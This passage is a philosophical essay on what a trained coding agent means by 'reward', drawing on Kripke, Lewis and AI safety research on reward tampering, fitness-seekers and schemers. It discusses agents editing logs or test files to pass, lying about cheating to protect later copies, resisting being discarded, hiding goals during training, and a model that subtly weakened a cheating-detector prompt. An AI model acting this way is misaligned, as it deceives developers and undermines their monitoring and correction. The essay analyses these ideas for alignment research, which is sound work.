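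Kripke later raised a more general doubt. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined a function, "quus", that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and otherwise gives 5. All this person's past sums fit both functions. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant addition by "plus", so that 68 plus 57 is 125 and not 5. He argued that this can't be settled by their habits, because habits are finite and include mistakes. We could likewise say that the coding agent meant two things by "reward": the verdict for every program written before it learned about the log, and the recorded score for every program written after that.

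If nothing answers Kripke's doubt, no word has a definite meaning, and the coding agent's "reward" is no less definite than any other word. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, argues that a good enough solution to the qua-problem would remove one obstacle to answering Kripke with a causal theory. Most people feel that quus is a silly interpretation of "plus", even if they can't say why, but the recorded score is not a silly interpretation of "reward". So an answer to Kripke might rule out the switch from verdict to score and still leave the agent with all four candidates.

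### Lewis's two replies

David Lewis offered two ways to narrow the choice. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* he treats a scientific term as defined by the role its theory gives it. To find what the term refers to, we replace it in the theory with "something" and look for the thing that makes the result true. If a later theory implies that a certain thing plays that role, it follows that the old term refers to that thing, and nobody has to decide to identify the two. Lewis remarks that reducing one theory to another is sometimes unavoidable.

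If only the recorded score could fill the role of "reward", the agent would have no choice about what the word referred to either. Once it learned how logging works, it would deduce that reward was the score. But an immature theory is usually wrong about something, so perhaps nothing exactly fills the role it gives "reward". Lewis came to allow that a term can then refer to an imperfect match, as long as that match deserves the name more than its rivals do.

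Which candidate best deserves the name "reward" depends on what the agent believed. If it was sure that reward never goes to a program that doesn't work, only intended success fits. If it thought of reward as an assessment of its work, the verdict fits best. If it thought of reward as a number given to one attempt independently of the others, the recorded score fits best, and if it thought of reward as what changes the agent, the update signal does. A trained agent might easily have held all four beliefs. Each candidate would then satisfy only one of them, and the best candidate would depend on how much weight each belief gets. Those weights are as hard to justify as the ones in the section on coherence.

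His other reply is to an argument of Putnam's. If words get their meanings only by making our total theory true, and the world has enough objects, then we can always find perverse interpretations that also make the theory true, for instance by swapping objects and adjusting every other word to compensate. The simplified agent without a light had this problem on a small scale, because swapping the verdict and the score in the mixed states left its model unchanged. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis answers that some things are more eligible than others to be what we mean, because they are more natural. Dorr and Hawthorne give an example in *Naturalness*. On Lewis's view, negative charge is a far more natural property than one that covers both negatively charged things and the parts of spoons.

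The blog post *Lewis on magnetism* describes the resulting theory as a balance between making the sentences that speakers accept come out true and giving their words natural referents. Philosophers dispute whether Lewis accepted it as a theory of how words get their meanings. Either way, it gives good reason to reject the quus interpretation, and also the interpretation on which the coding agent meant the verdict until it learned about the log.

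It is much less clear how naturalness would rank the four candidates. None of them is close to natural by the standards of physics. A recorded score is a pattern of charges on one machine and of magnetised spots on another, a verdict depends on what counts as a grader, and intended success depends on what the designers had in mind. The update signal has a tidy mathematical role, but algorithms compute it in different ways, and in GRPO it depends on fifteen other attempts. If naturalness favours any of the four, the margin is small, and the agent's own beliefs could easily outweigh it.

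### Whether "reward" is a natural category

Some AI researchers think that minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, which would make naturalness less mysterious. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that an abstraction summarises the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that such summaries can usually be quite short. He hypothesises that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones. The blog post *Elementary Condensation* attributes a similar claim to Eisenstat's theory of condensation.

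The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches with the vision model.

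Several groups re-examined this claim in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items they placed near each other, but not in how near they placed them.

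Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more items. With 1,024 pairs, about 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours matched, but with fifteen million pairs only 0.8% did. Agreement held steady when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. For a photograph of a car, a vision model's nearest match might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make.

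The question was still open in October 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations among items from the exact distances between them, and its results suggested that relations converge both locally and across the whole collection. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links behind the whole-collection result joined items to their nearest neighbours, so the whole-collection measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the ten nearest neighbours being closer in a larger collection. They think the studies disagree largely because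 some use stricter tests of agreement than others.

None of these studies looked at concepts of reward, but we would expect roughly this pattern, broad agreement with differences in detail, to cause trouble here. Almost any trained agent might form the broad category of "doing well in training". The verdict, the score and the update signal are details within it, like the pose and the make of the car.

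Even where concepts converge, the world may not be the only reason. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three explanations researchers have offered: training favours simple representations, larger models share a wider range of representations, and few representations work for many tasks at once. The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares convergence to sharks and dolphins evolving similar shapes, both because they needed to swim fast and because they had spines. Octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

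The post's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary pictures of apples but may confidently label an apple a toaster if someone makes tiny changes to the picture in order to fool them. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. So how well a classifier's concept matches ours depends partly on how its designers built it. The candidate meanings of "reward" also agree on ordinary tasks, but an agent that looks for ways to get more reward may find cases where they differ, much as someone altering pictures finds ones that a classifier mislabels.

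An agent's senses also affect which concepts it forms. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except for their cameras. One camera is colour and the other is black-and-white, so only the first system forms a concept of blue. Likewise, a coding agent with a light controlled by the recorded score might form a concept of the score that an agent without the light would lack. But one reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* expects agents with different senses to still share many concepts, since all of them need to predict well with limited resources. *An Ontology of Representations* takes a middle position, arguing that size and architecture don't lead to objective representations as automatically as some people claim, but that the order of events in the world does constrain what models learn.

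A natural category can also disappear, because natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. In ordinary training, the verdict and the score share a natural latent, at least approximately. But if half of all programs passed and the agent tampered with the log until the score matched the verdict only half the time, the two would share no information for "reward" to summarise.

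If the hypothesis were entirely true, every sufficiently capable agent would form separate concepts of working programs, verdicts, scores and updates, because each helps predict how training will go. These agents would have the same list of candidates, but they could still disagree about which one an earlier, cruder agent had meant by "reward".

### Reward as evidence of something else

All this assumes that the agent's reward was one of the things in the training process. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests that those things might instead be evidence of what the agent values.

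He starts with a standard learning rule. An agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward to expect in each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it corrects its estimate by the error

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. The mouse expected nothing, so the prediction error is 1, and it learns to expect cheese after the sound. Once it fully expects the cheese, the error is 0 even though the reward is still 1. The mouse presumably still wants the cheese, which is another reason not to assume that agents want whatever changes them.

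In this rule, r is both the signal the agent learns from and the quantity it is supposed to maximise. On what we can call the constitutive reading, what the agent values is reward itself. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for humans. If we valued our brains' reward signals, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them, and science and love would matter only as ways of getting more signals. If reward were instead the achievement of our goals, we would have to explain how we learned those goals without already having a target to learn from.

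On his evidential reading, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. He compares this to sight, where light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Someone who triggers their own reward signals is creating an illusion, and a rational agent that knows this will ignore those signals.

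For the coding agent, this reading counts against wanting the update signal or the recorded score, if it learns from those. An agent that treated the score as evidence would not edit the log, because that would corrupt the evidence. The score could be evidence of intended success, but it could also be evidence of the verdict. De Font-Reaulx shows that a Bayesian agent's estimates will settle on the true basic value if its model is right and its evidence isn't systematically misleading. They may not if, for example, healthy eating has value but sugar triggers the signal.

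The following example, which is not his, shows how an agent could go wrong. The coding agent considers two hypotheses about the score. On the first, the grader's verdict is what is valuable, and the score always reports it correctly. On the second, working programs are what is valuable, and the score is wrong about them 1% of the time. Whenever the grader is right, the observed score has a probability of 1 on the first hypothesis and 0.99 on the second, so a hundred such tasks favour the first by about 2.7 to 1. When the agent notices that the grader has passed a broken program, the probabilities are 1 and 0.01, which favours the first hypothesis by another factor of 100. Each mistake the agent notices therefore makes it surer that approval was what mattered. To resist this conclusion, it would need to start with a strong belief, from a source other than the scores, that graders only approximate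 what is valuable.

The evidential reading also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to find. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by the part it plays in an agent's thinking, and gives the example of Kurt, who spends his life trying to be holy. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. A coding agent could likewise spend its time estimating a "true reward" that corresponds to none of the four candidates.

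### Knowing what the word meant and wanting it

Even if every theory of reference agreed that "reward" meant the update signal, the agent would still have to decide what to do. A thirsty traveller from Earth who landed on Twin Earth and learned that the liquid in the lakes isn't water might drink it anyway. A chemist who had come to collect water would leave it alone. They agree about what "water" refers to, but the chemist wants H2O and the traveller wants something to drink.

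A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar point about morality. People have concepts of both egoism and altruism, but are neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless. Our instincts determine what moves us, not the concepts we use to sort the world. The coding agent could accept that "reward" referred to the update signal and find that it had only ever cared about getting programs to pass. It would then stop calling this "reward" but keep pursuing it.

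A theory of reference doesn't give an agent a further preference for pursuing whatever its old word referred to, but an agent might have one anyway. Its view of reference would then affect what it pursued. An agent persuaded by the causal argument might pursue the update signal, and one persuaded by Lewis might pursue whichever candidate best fits its early beliefs. An agent persuaded by Field would conclude that its word had no single referent and would need another basis for choosing what to pursue.

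Tan's theory identifies wanting something with treating it as a reward, but this doesn't close the gap. On the theory, what an agent wants depends on what produces a learning signal in it. If passing verdicts produce that signal, the agent wants passing verdicts, even if it has read Kripke and decided that "reward" meant something else.

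## Which link in the causal chain, and over what span

A coding agent that knows how its training works still has to settle which link in the chain from task to weight update it wants, and over what span. It could want reward for its current action, for everything it does on the current task, or for every copy of the model that will ever run.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, that an advanced agent could determine by experiment which link in the causal chain "reward" referred to.

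### The box, the camera and a piece of paper

An article in The Conversation describes a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box and passes the number to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its rewards.

The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the paper shows 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so the box hypothesis is false. From then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees, which it can do without improving the world.

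Cohen goes through the assumptions behind this argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them lead to the experiment:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it will pay for useful information.
3. It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
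4. The experiment is cheap.

Two more assumptions concern how dangerous such an agent would be: that it could find a way to seize control of its reward, and that it could defeat people who tried to stop it.

The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Cohen says that if one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards, it shouldn't bother with a test. To put some invented numbers on this, suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step by honest work and could earn 1 a step with a piece of paper if the camera hypothesis is true. The test costs it one honest reward. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, it breaks even when it cares about 150 later rewards:

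0.01 × (1 − 0.6) × 150 = 0.6

An agent that looks 100 steps ahead would never run the test, but one that looks 1,000 steps ahead would. If the probability were one in a billion, an agent would have to care about 1.5 billion later rewards to run it. So two agents with the same beliefs can reach different accounts of their reward because one considers rewards further into the future.

The third assumption concerns the agent's starting beliefs, and Cohen thinks it fails for some agents. An agent trained only on chess could suppose that it gets reward for winning. The rival hypothesis involves a planet with a computer that simulates a game and decides who won. That hypothesis is so much more complicated that the agent would take the first one for granted. Cohen adds that it makes no difference whether we describe this agent as believing that reward comes from winning or as simply wanting to win.

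Designers might be able to push an agent's starting beliefs in that direction. One of Cohen's interviewers suggests that designers could hold up the paper during training and signal to the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could then suppose reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that cancels it. But this is a little more complicated than the original camera hypothesis, while the box hypothesis is as simple as before. With enough such exceptions, the agent might never consider the camera hypothesis, and Cohen would like people to investigate whether that could work.

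### What the experiment can settle

Suppose the coding agent receives its recorded score as an input after each program. It could change a 0 to a 1 in the log and check which number it receives. If it receives a 1, reward isn't the verdict. It could then change the number after it leaves the log and find that reward isn't the recorded score either. Every such test favours the later link, because the agent receives whatever that link contains, regardless of the earlier one. The agent can't test the update signal this way, because it doesn't receive that signal.

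The agent may stop before the last link, though. Cohen mentions alternatives to the camera hypothesis, such as the number that travels down a wire or the value in a memory cell. But an agent that already gets a 1 from a piece of paper can't get a higher reward by learning about the wire. Cohen also thinks an agent almost certain of maximal reward forever would be wary of untried actions such as taking its computer apart. So it might keep maximising what the camera sees without any evidence that favours the camera over the wire.

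A more serious difficulty is that the experiment only shows which link predicts the number that arrives, and so what the agent should pursue if it wants that number. On de Font-Reaulx's evidential reading, a reward signal is evidence of something else that the agent values. An agent that saw the paper would then conclude that the paper had spoiled its evidence about the box, and would take the paper away. This agent and one that wants the number would agree about everything that happened but still pursue different things.

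Cohen describes reward as an observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, which sounds much like the evidential reading. But his agent's hypotheses are all about which number will arrive. It can't consider the possibility that the number it received was wrong, so its design rules out one way of understanding the experiment.

One interviewer asks where the reward is really coming from. Cohen answers that if the agent never interferes with the channel, the box and the camera are equally correct. On this view, the agent doesn't discover by experiment what it had been pursuing all along, because nothing distinguished the box from the camera before the experiment.

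### Whether a language model observes its reward

The agent in this argument receives rewards and remembers them. Cohen's interviewer objects that training may use reward to select agents without ever giving it to them. The interviewer compares this to a breeder who has ten dogs from one litter and breeds from whichever does best at a task. Later generations do the task well, but no dog ever got a treat for it.

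Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a language model in much the same way. Scoring and updating happen after the model finishes a task, and it starts the next one with changed weights but no memory of a score. It therefore has no series of numbers to explain, so the box-and-camera argument doesn't apply.

There are exceptions. Some training algorithms use a second network that learns to predict reward, and this network may share weights with the one that acts. GRPO doesn't need a second network. Some models also take a target reward as an input.

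Cohen's more general reply is that an agent in an unfamiliar situation has to learn while it is there what it should be trying to achieve. For example, an agent that plays one new video game after another can succeed only if it treats something it sees, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal. It can then interfere with what it sees. Similarly, an assistant that treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as information about its goal could interfere with what its microphone picks up. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person would without trying to get reward.

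This reply shows that capable agents need to observe something about their goals, but not necessarily the reward used in training. The coding agent can run tests and read the output while it works. If it edits the test file and reruns the tests, it sees a pass, but not whether the grader will use the edited file, what the log will contain or how its weights will change. Its experiments could lead it to want the word "pass" on its screen, but it can't learn from them which of the hidden links strengthened its behaviour.

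Developers can also show a model its rewards by putting them in the text it reads. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a numerical score after each answer, then asked them to try again with all their earlier answers and scores included in the prompt. The answers improved as these accumulated, even when the same model produced the scores. The paper concludes that language models can optimise a reward they observe, with no change to their weights.

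*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that explanation. Kwon and colleagues ran six models on four benchmarks. When they reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or removed them, the models improved almost as much as before. Instructions to explore or to reason about the rewards made little difference. The record of earlier attempts helped, but shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones. The models did read the rewards, but the effect was small.

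Both experiments measured performance, so they don't show what goals the models had. Still, a model that improves just as much with its scores reversed is probably not working out where those scores come from. Cohen's agent is assumed to be much more capable than these models, and later models may behave more like it.

For now, a language model is more likely to learn about its reward by reading, as the models did in Højmark and colleagues' experiment with invented documents. The coding agent can learn from a document that the verdict becomes a score and that the score becomes an update. Once the agent believes this, it has no uncertainty left for a piece of paper to resolve, but it still has to choose whether "reward" means the verdict, the score or the update.

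### Goals further along the chain

Training might determine the agent's choice by strengthening some goals more than others. The blog post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people have predicted very different motives for powerful AIs, including reward, a mixture of habits that depend on context, and almost arbitrary long-term goals. People justify each prediction in the same way, by arguing that an AI with that motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

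Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seeker" for an agent that wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to being selected. A schemer wants some consequence of being selected, such as power, and seeks high reward as a means to it. A schemer has to keep track of why it is going along with training. If that reasoning never affects what the schemer does in training, the reasoning may disappear, and the agent would then be a fitness-seeker.

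The familiar kind of fitness-seeker wants reward on the current episode. Redwood Research describes two others that want something later in the chain. One wants a high return on its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, the program reinforces an action taken at time t in proportion to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

Here each r is a reward and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The third kind of fitness-seeker wants to influence deployment, meaning what the AI does once people are using it, and will give up reward if that helps.

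For example, suppose the coding agent plans, writes and documents a program, receiving rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for the three steps, and γ is 0.9. The return on planning is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, the return on writing is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, and the return on documenting is 1. While documenting, the agent finds a way to go back and change the 0 to a 1, but this would lower its reward for documenting to 0.5. An agent that wanted the highest total reward for the episode would make the change, because the total would rise from 2 to 2.5, but an agent that wanted the highest return on its current action would not, because that return would fall from 1 to 0.5.

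Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action has a return equal to that reward. The two goals then lead to the same behaviour, so this kind of training could produce either agent. Redwood Research notes that "reward on the episode" isn't well defined when there are several rewards, and that the total is only one way to read it.

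When the two goals do lead to different behaviour, training favours the agent that wants return. Return "screens off" reward in the statistical sense, meaning that once we know an action's return, the rewards that went into it don't help us predict how strongly training will reinforce the action.

Influence can screen off return in the same way. Some algorithms limit how far one training step can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no more reinforcement. Suppose the coding agent can write a safe program that returns 1, or a risky one that has a 10% chance of returning 20 and otherwise returns nothing. The risky program's average return is higher, at 2. But if reinforcement stops growing once the return reaches 2, the safe program earns a reinforcement of 1 and the risky one earns 0.2 on average. An agent that wanted return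 would write the risky program, so training would strengthen it less than an agent that wanted influence and wrote the safe one. Redwood Research adds that training might instead produce an agent that wants return but cares little about very high returns.

In the running example, return is close to the update signal. It has the same role in a basic algorithm as the advantage has in GRPO. Influence on deployment comes after the update signal, so it adds another candidate to the end of the chain.

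### Whether reflection has a reason to stop

An agent that wanted a high score and understood this causal chain might feel some pressure to move its goal to a later link. The score mattered in training only because it affected the update, and the update mattered only because it affected what the model would do later. If the agent's real concern was "whatever training selects for", it would have no reason to settle on the score or the update rather than the later behavior.

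However, not every agent has that concern. The facts about screening off explain which goals training tends to produce, but they don't give an agent that already wants something definite a reason to change what it wants. An agent that wants high scores would refuse to start wanting influence instead, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

People have already faced a choice like this. Evolution favoured those who left descendants, and plenty of people know it, but few men respond by donating to sperm banks as often as they can. When the interviewer at Hear This Idea raises the comparison with evolution, Cohen replies that evolution is slow and sperm banks are recent. After many more generations, he expects more people to try explicitly to have as many descendants as possible. He expects training algorithms to get rid of other goals much faster, partly because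 they can use a model of the world to train an agent on situations that have never occurred. Even if he is right, selection would change what later people and agents want, whereas learning about evolution has left most people's goals unchanged.

An agent in an ontological crisis has no definite goal to protect, so it could choose either reward or survival when the two conflict. Redwood Research imagines an agent that got through all of training by trying to maximise reward on each episode. Reward and survival had always gone together, but now a high reward will clearly lead developers to discard the agent. Redwood Research finds it natural to suppose that the agent would want to avoid being discarded, and would see it as an irrelevant detail that reward no longer decides what survives. Another agent with the same history might take the reward, and neither would be mistaken about how training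 works.

An agent could also move its goal back along the chain by asking what each link was for. The log exists because somebody wanted a record of the verdict, and the grader exists because somebody wanted programs that work, so the goal would move from the score to the verdict and then to intended success. Redwood Research mentions an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but whose training has led it to believe, wrongly, that users want whatever earns reward, so it acts mostly like a reward-seeker. If someone convinced it that the user didn't want this, it might behave better, because its goal would move towards the start of the chain.

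So an agent tends towards influence if it keeps asking what its reward led to, and towards intended success if it keeps asking what its reward was for. Neither question gives it a reason to settle on the verdict or the recorded score. It could still settle on one of them because it likes that one, or because it stopped asking.

Redwood Research doubts that any fitness-seeking goal would be stable once the agent had thought about it. Concepts like reward and return don't apply well to many situations, and it is unclear how such an agent would view having complete control of its reward process, or of the stars. Also, an agent that cares only about its current reward has little reason to make its later self care about the same thing. If it has even a slight interest in the distant future, that interest may come to dominate. Redwood Research concedes that this isn't certain, because changes to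 an agent's motives also have short-term effects, so its short-term motives may lead it to resist those changes.

Once developers have deployed an agent that wants influence, it may have nearly all the short-term influence it can get. Its weaker concern for later influence could then determine most of what it does.

If long-term goals win out in this way, it is because agents that have them do more to keep them. This would help us predict what such agents will want, but it wouldn't be evidence that "reward" had meant anything long-term. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation. Selection may therefore tell us a good deal about an agent's initial goals but much less about the goals it will have after reflection.

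### How much counts as one episode

An agent that takes "reward" to mean the recorded score still has to decide which scores to count. The obvious choice is the score for the current episode, but it may be unclear where an episode ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as the actions that share a reward with the current one, which does not have to match a single conversation. Several conversations that earn one shared reward are all part of the same episode, while the coding agent's check of its own program for mistakes is a different episode if the check is rewarded separately.

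*Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode from the one over which training actually gives the model an incentive to plan. We might call each coding task an episode because the reward comes at the end, or because nothing the agent does in one task has an obvious effect on the next. But if the agent can leave a useful file for the next task, and training reinforces this using both scores, the incentive covers both tasks. An agent that wanted reward "on this episode" would then have to decide whether it had meant one task or both, so its concept of an episode can have more than one meaning, as its concept of reward did.

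An agent could also want reward beyond the episode, for every copy of the model that shares its weights or for an even larger group. The difference matters when episodes affect each other. Suppose the coding agent cheats on a task and then, in a separate episode, can earn reward for saying honestly whether it cheated. It will confess if it cares only about reward in the current episode, but it may lie if it also cares about reward for later copies, because developers who learn about the cheat could fix the flaw that allowed it.

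The table compares four goals, taking reward on the episode to mean the total.

| Opportunity | Return on the action | Reward on the episode | Reward for all copies | Influence on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an earlier score in this episode by more than it costs the current action | no | yes | yes | if it helps |
| Give up some score so that another copy gains more | no | no | yes | if it helps |
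| Take a high score that will make developers discard the model | yes | yes | only if it outweighs later losses | no |

### How training could set the span

The order of training may influence which models an agent counts as itself. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has read many texts that treat an AI as one thing with one name. Developers may also have trained it to have a stable character that all its copies share. If it begins to want reward at this stage, the self it wants reward for may include every copy, and perhaps every model with the same name.

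Reinforcement learning can then narrow this goal if episodes affect each other. An agent gets a lower score if it gives up reward to help another copy or spends time leaving clues for later episodes. If episodes never affect each other, the wider goal does little to lower the agent's score, so it may survive training. A shrewd enough agent could also protect the wider goal by acting, until training ended, as though only the current episode mattered.

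An agent that wanted reward for all its copies would need only a small change to become one that wanted reward on the episode, because it would just need a narrower idea of itself. An agent that wanted paperclips, by contrast, would need an entirely new goal. Training may leave language models with a rather weak idea of what they are, and that idea also seems to differ between models.

Researchers who weighed these pressures in 2026 reached no firm conclusion. For reward-seekers deployed in the near future, they tentatively gave a 55% probability to agents that want reward only on the episode, 25% to agents that want it beyond the episode and protect that goal during training, and 20% to agents that want it beyond the episode but don't protect that goal. The narrow and wide spans are therefore close to equally likely, at 55% and 45%, but these figures are judgements and aren't based on measurement.

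Meinke has criticised the case for expecting goals with a narrow span, which he calls indexical. An agent can state an indexical goal only by referring to its own position, as in "my reward in this episode". Two copies of a model that both state this goal have different goals, just as two people who both say "I want to win" do. Meinke thinks arguments from what models learn before reinforcement learning could equally favour goals about something in the outside world.

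Meinke finds it plausible that training several agents together would make each of them pursue its own reward. But developers also train agents to hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, and to continue a long job after condensing their record of it several times. Such an agent has an incentive to identify with its other instances. He expects that current training includes much more of this kind of work than competition between agents.

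He also cites, as mild evidence, a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward. When asked to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect this kind of cheating, the model reasoned about how to make the prompt subtly worse. The classifier would not be applied to that episode, so weakening it could not raise the model's reward there. Meinke's explanation is that the model wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily, and so valued reward in a way that was at least partly non-indexical.

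This is a single model that researchers built to study such cheating, although they borrowed training environments from real development. Other explanations are possible. For example, the model might have been acting as it thought a cheat would, and a cheat would dislike a detector.

Even if Meinke is right about the span, the case does little to identify the link. A good classifier would make it harder for a program that didn't work to earn a favourable verdict, a high score or a positive update, and the model could have wanted any of these for its later copies. Only intended success fits badly, since a model that wanted working programs would have had reason to improve the classifier.

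### Whether episode boundaries are arbitrary

Reflection might widen the span. The researchers who gave those probabilities speculate that an agent could come to see the boundary between episodes as arbitrary, feel sympathy for its other episodes, or decide that egoism is indefensible.

The first of these resembles Parfit's argument from below. The next episode will have the same weights and differ mainly in which conversation the model remembers. If that difference seems trivial, the agent may conclude that reward in the next episode matters as much as reward in this one. But training will soon change the weights a little, and the next version of the model will differ slightly more. The agent could extend this reasoning step by step until it cared about the rewards of every AI, unless it had some other reason to stop earlier.

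The same doubt could also shrink the span. An agent that wants return on its current action already treats its other actions as separate, even those in the same episode. If a shared reward is too arbitrary a reason to divide one episode from another, it may also be too arbitrary a reason to group the actions within an episode. An agent that disliked arbitrary boundaries could therefore end up caring about everything or about a single action.

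Whether the episode boundary is arbitrary depends on which link the agent wants. If it wants training to reinforce what it is doing now, the boundary separates the rewards that can do this from those that can't. If it wants high recorded scores wherever they occur, a score from another episode is as good as one from this episode. If it wants influence on deployment, its goal already lies beyond the episode.

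Sympathy could widen the span without any argument about boundaries. But an agent that felt sympathy would already want something besides its own reward, probably because of what it learned from human writing. An agent without that background might understand the argument against egoism and not be moved by it.

### After training ends

The span may also have to cover situations outside training. Redwood Research distinguishes two ways an agent might handle them. One agent always acts as if it is in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. It imagines the most likely way its situation could still be part of training and does what would earn reward there. Another agent weights its desire for reward by the probability it assigns to being in training. If that probability is 2%, its other motives will have much more influence on what it does.

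Training might favour the first agent, because the second may slack off when it wrongly believes training is over. But this pressure will be weak if, during training, the agent is never as confident that it has been deployed as it will be later. An agent could then leave training with either disposition.

If both agents learn for certain that training has ended, the first keeps seeking the reward it would have received. The second turns to its other goals, which might be writing programs that work or gaining power over the long term.

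## Preferences about how to reflect, and the order of reflection

The coding agent's own preferences about reflection might settle whether it should ask what its reward led to or what its reward was for. It has a reason to choose intended success if it prefers goals that its designers approve of, or the recorded score if it prefers goals whose achievement it can easily check. Such a meta-preference could pick out one candidate even if there was never a fact about what "reward" meant.

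But training produced the agent's meta-preferences as well as its goals. Suppose training rewarded the coding agent for adding a measurable test to every program, and the agent came to like measurable things in general. That preference would now determine what the agent works for, and the agent might not approve of that. To decide whether it approves, it needs a further preference about its meta-preferences, and it can question that preference in the same way.

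It also isn't obvious that meta-preferences should take priority. An agent may want to edit the log and also want not to want this. Training gave it both preferences, and the second isn't more important just because it is about the first.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a system can modify something only by relying on a supplement outside the operation, and that the usual picture of self-reference collapses when the system modifies the supplement too. If so, an agent can't revise everything at once, and whatever it holds fixed at a given step will partly determine what it decides.

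One can reply that the regress stops at preferences the agent approves of when it judges them by those same preferences, that it stops at standards every reflective agent shares, or that it doesn't have to stop.

### Preferences that approve of themselves

A fixed point of a procedure is an input that the procedure returns unchanged. Here it would be a set of preferences and meta-preferences that the agent would keep when judging by those same preferences.

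*Metagoals Endowing* (2024) applies two fixed-point theorems to systems that modify their own goals, though it only sketches the proofs. The contraction mapping theorem covers procedures that bring any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion each time. Such a procedure has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the procedure from any starting point converges to it. Schauder's theorem has much weaker requirements, roughly that the procedure is continuous and stays within a suitable bounded set. It guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many.

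For example, let w be the weight the coding agent puts on the verdict, with the rest on the recorded score. It might revise this weight repeatedly by either of two formulas:

new w = 0.5w + 0.3

new w = w² ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

With the 0.5w + 0.3 formula, the agent's weight moves halfway to 0.6 each time, so it approaches 0.6 from any starting weight. The formula with squares might suit an agent that prefers clear-cut goals. With that formula, a starting weight of 0.6 goes to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, and approaches 1, while a starting weight of 0.4 approaches 0. So a small difference in starting weight determines whether the agent ends up wanting the verdict or the score.

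Even the agent that always reaches 0.6 does so because of its formula. If training had given it a formula with 0.1 in place of 0.3, it would always have reached 0.2.

Self-approval is also a weak test, since the agent would approve of whichever of the four candidates it had settled on. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that this kind of reflection ends when the agent is satisfied with its values, whether or not they resemble the ones it started with. Mistakes therefore tend to end reflection too early, because an agent that reaches a self-approving state by error will stay there, much as de Blanc's search could get stuck in a local optimum.

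### Standards that every reflective agent shares

Any capable agent has reason to get its facts right and avoid mistakes about how to achieve its goals. For instance, an agent that wants a large update signal should find out whether the training program still reads the log before editing it. Agents with very different training might share these standards, and the regress could stop there.

However, the standards mostly help an agent get what it already wants. The coding agent could know everything about its training and still face the same four candidates. If it can't work out from what it knows now which of two things to want for its own sake, more knowledge of the same kind seems unlikely to help.

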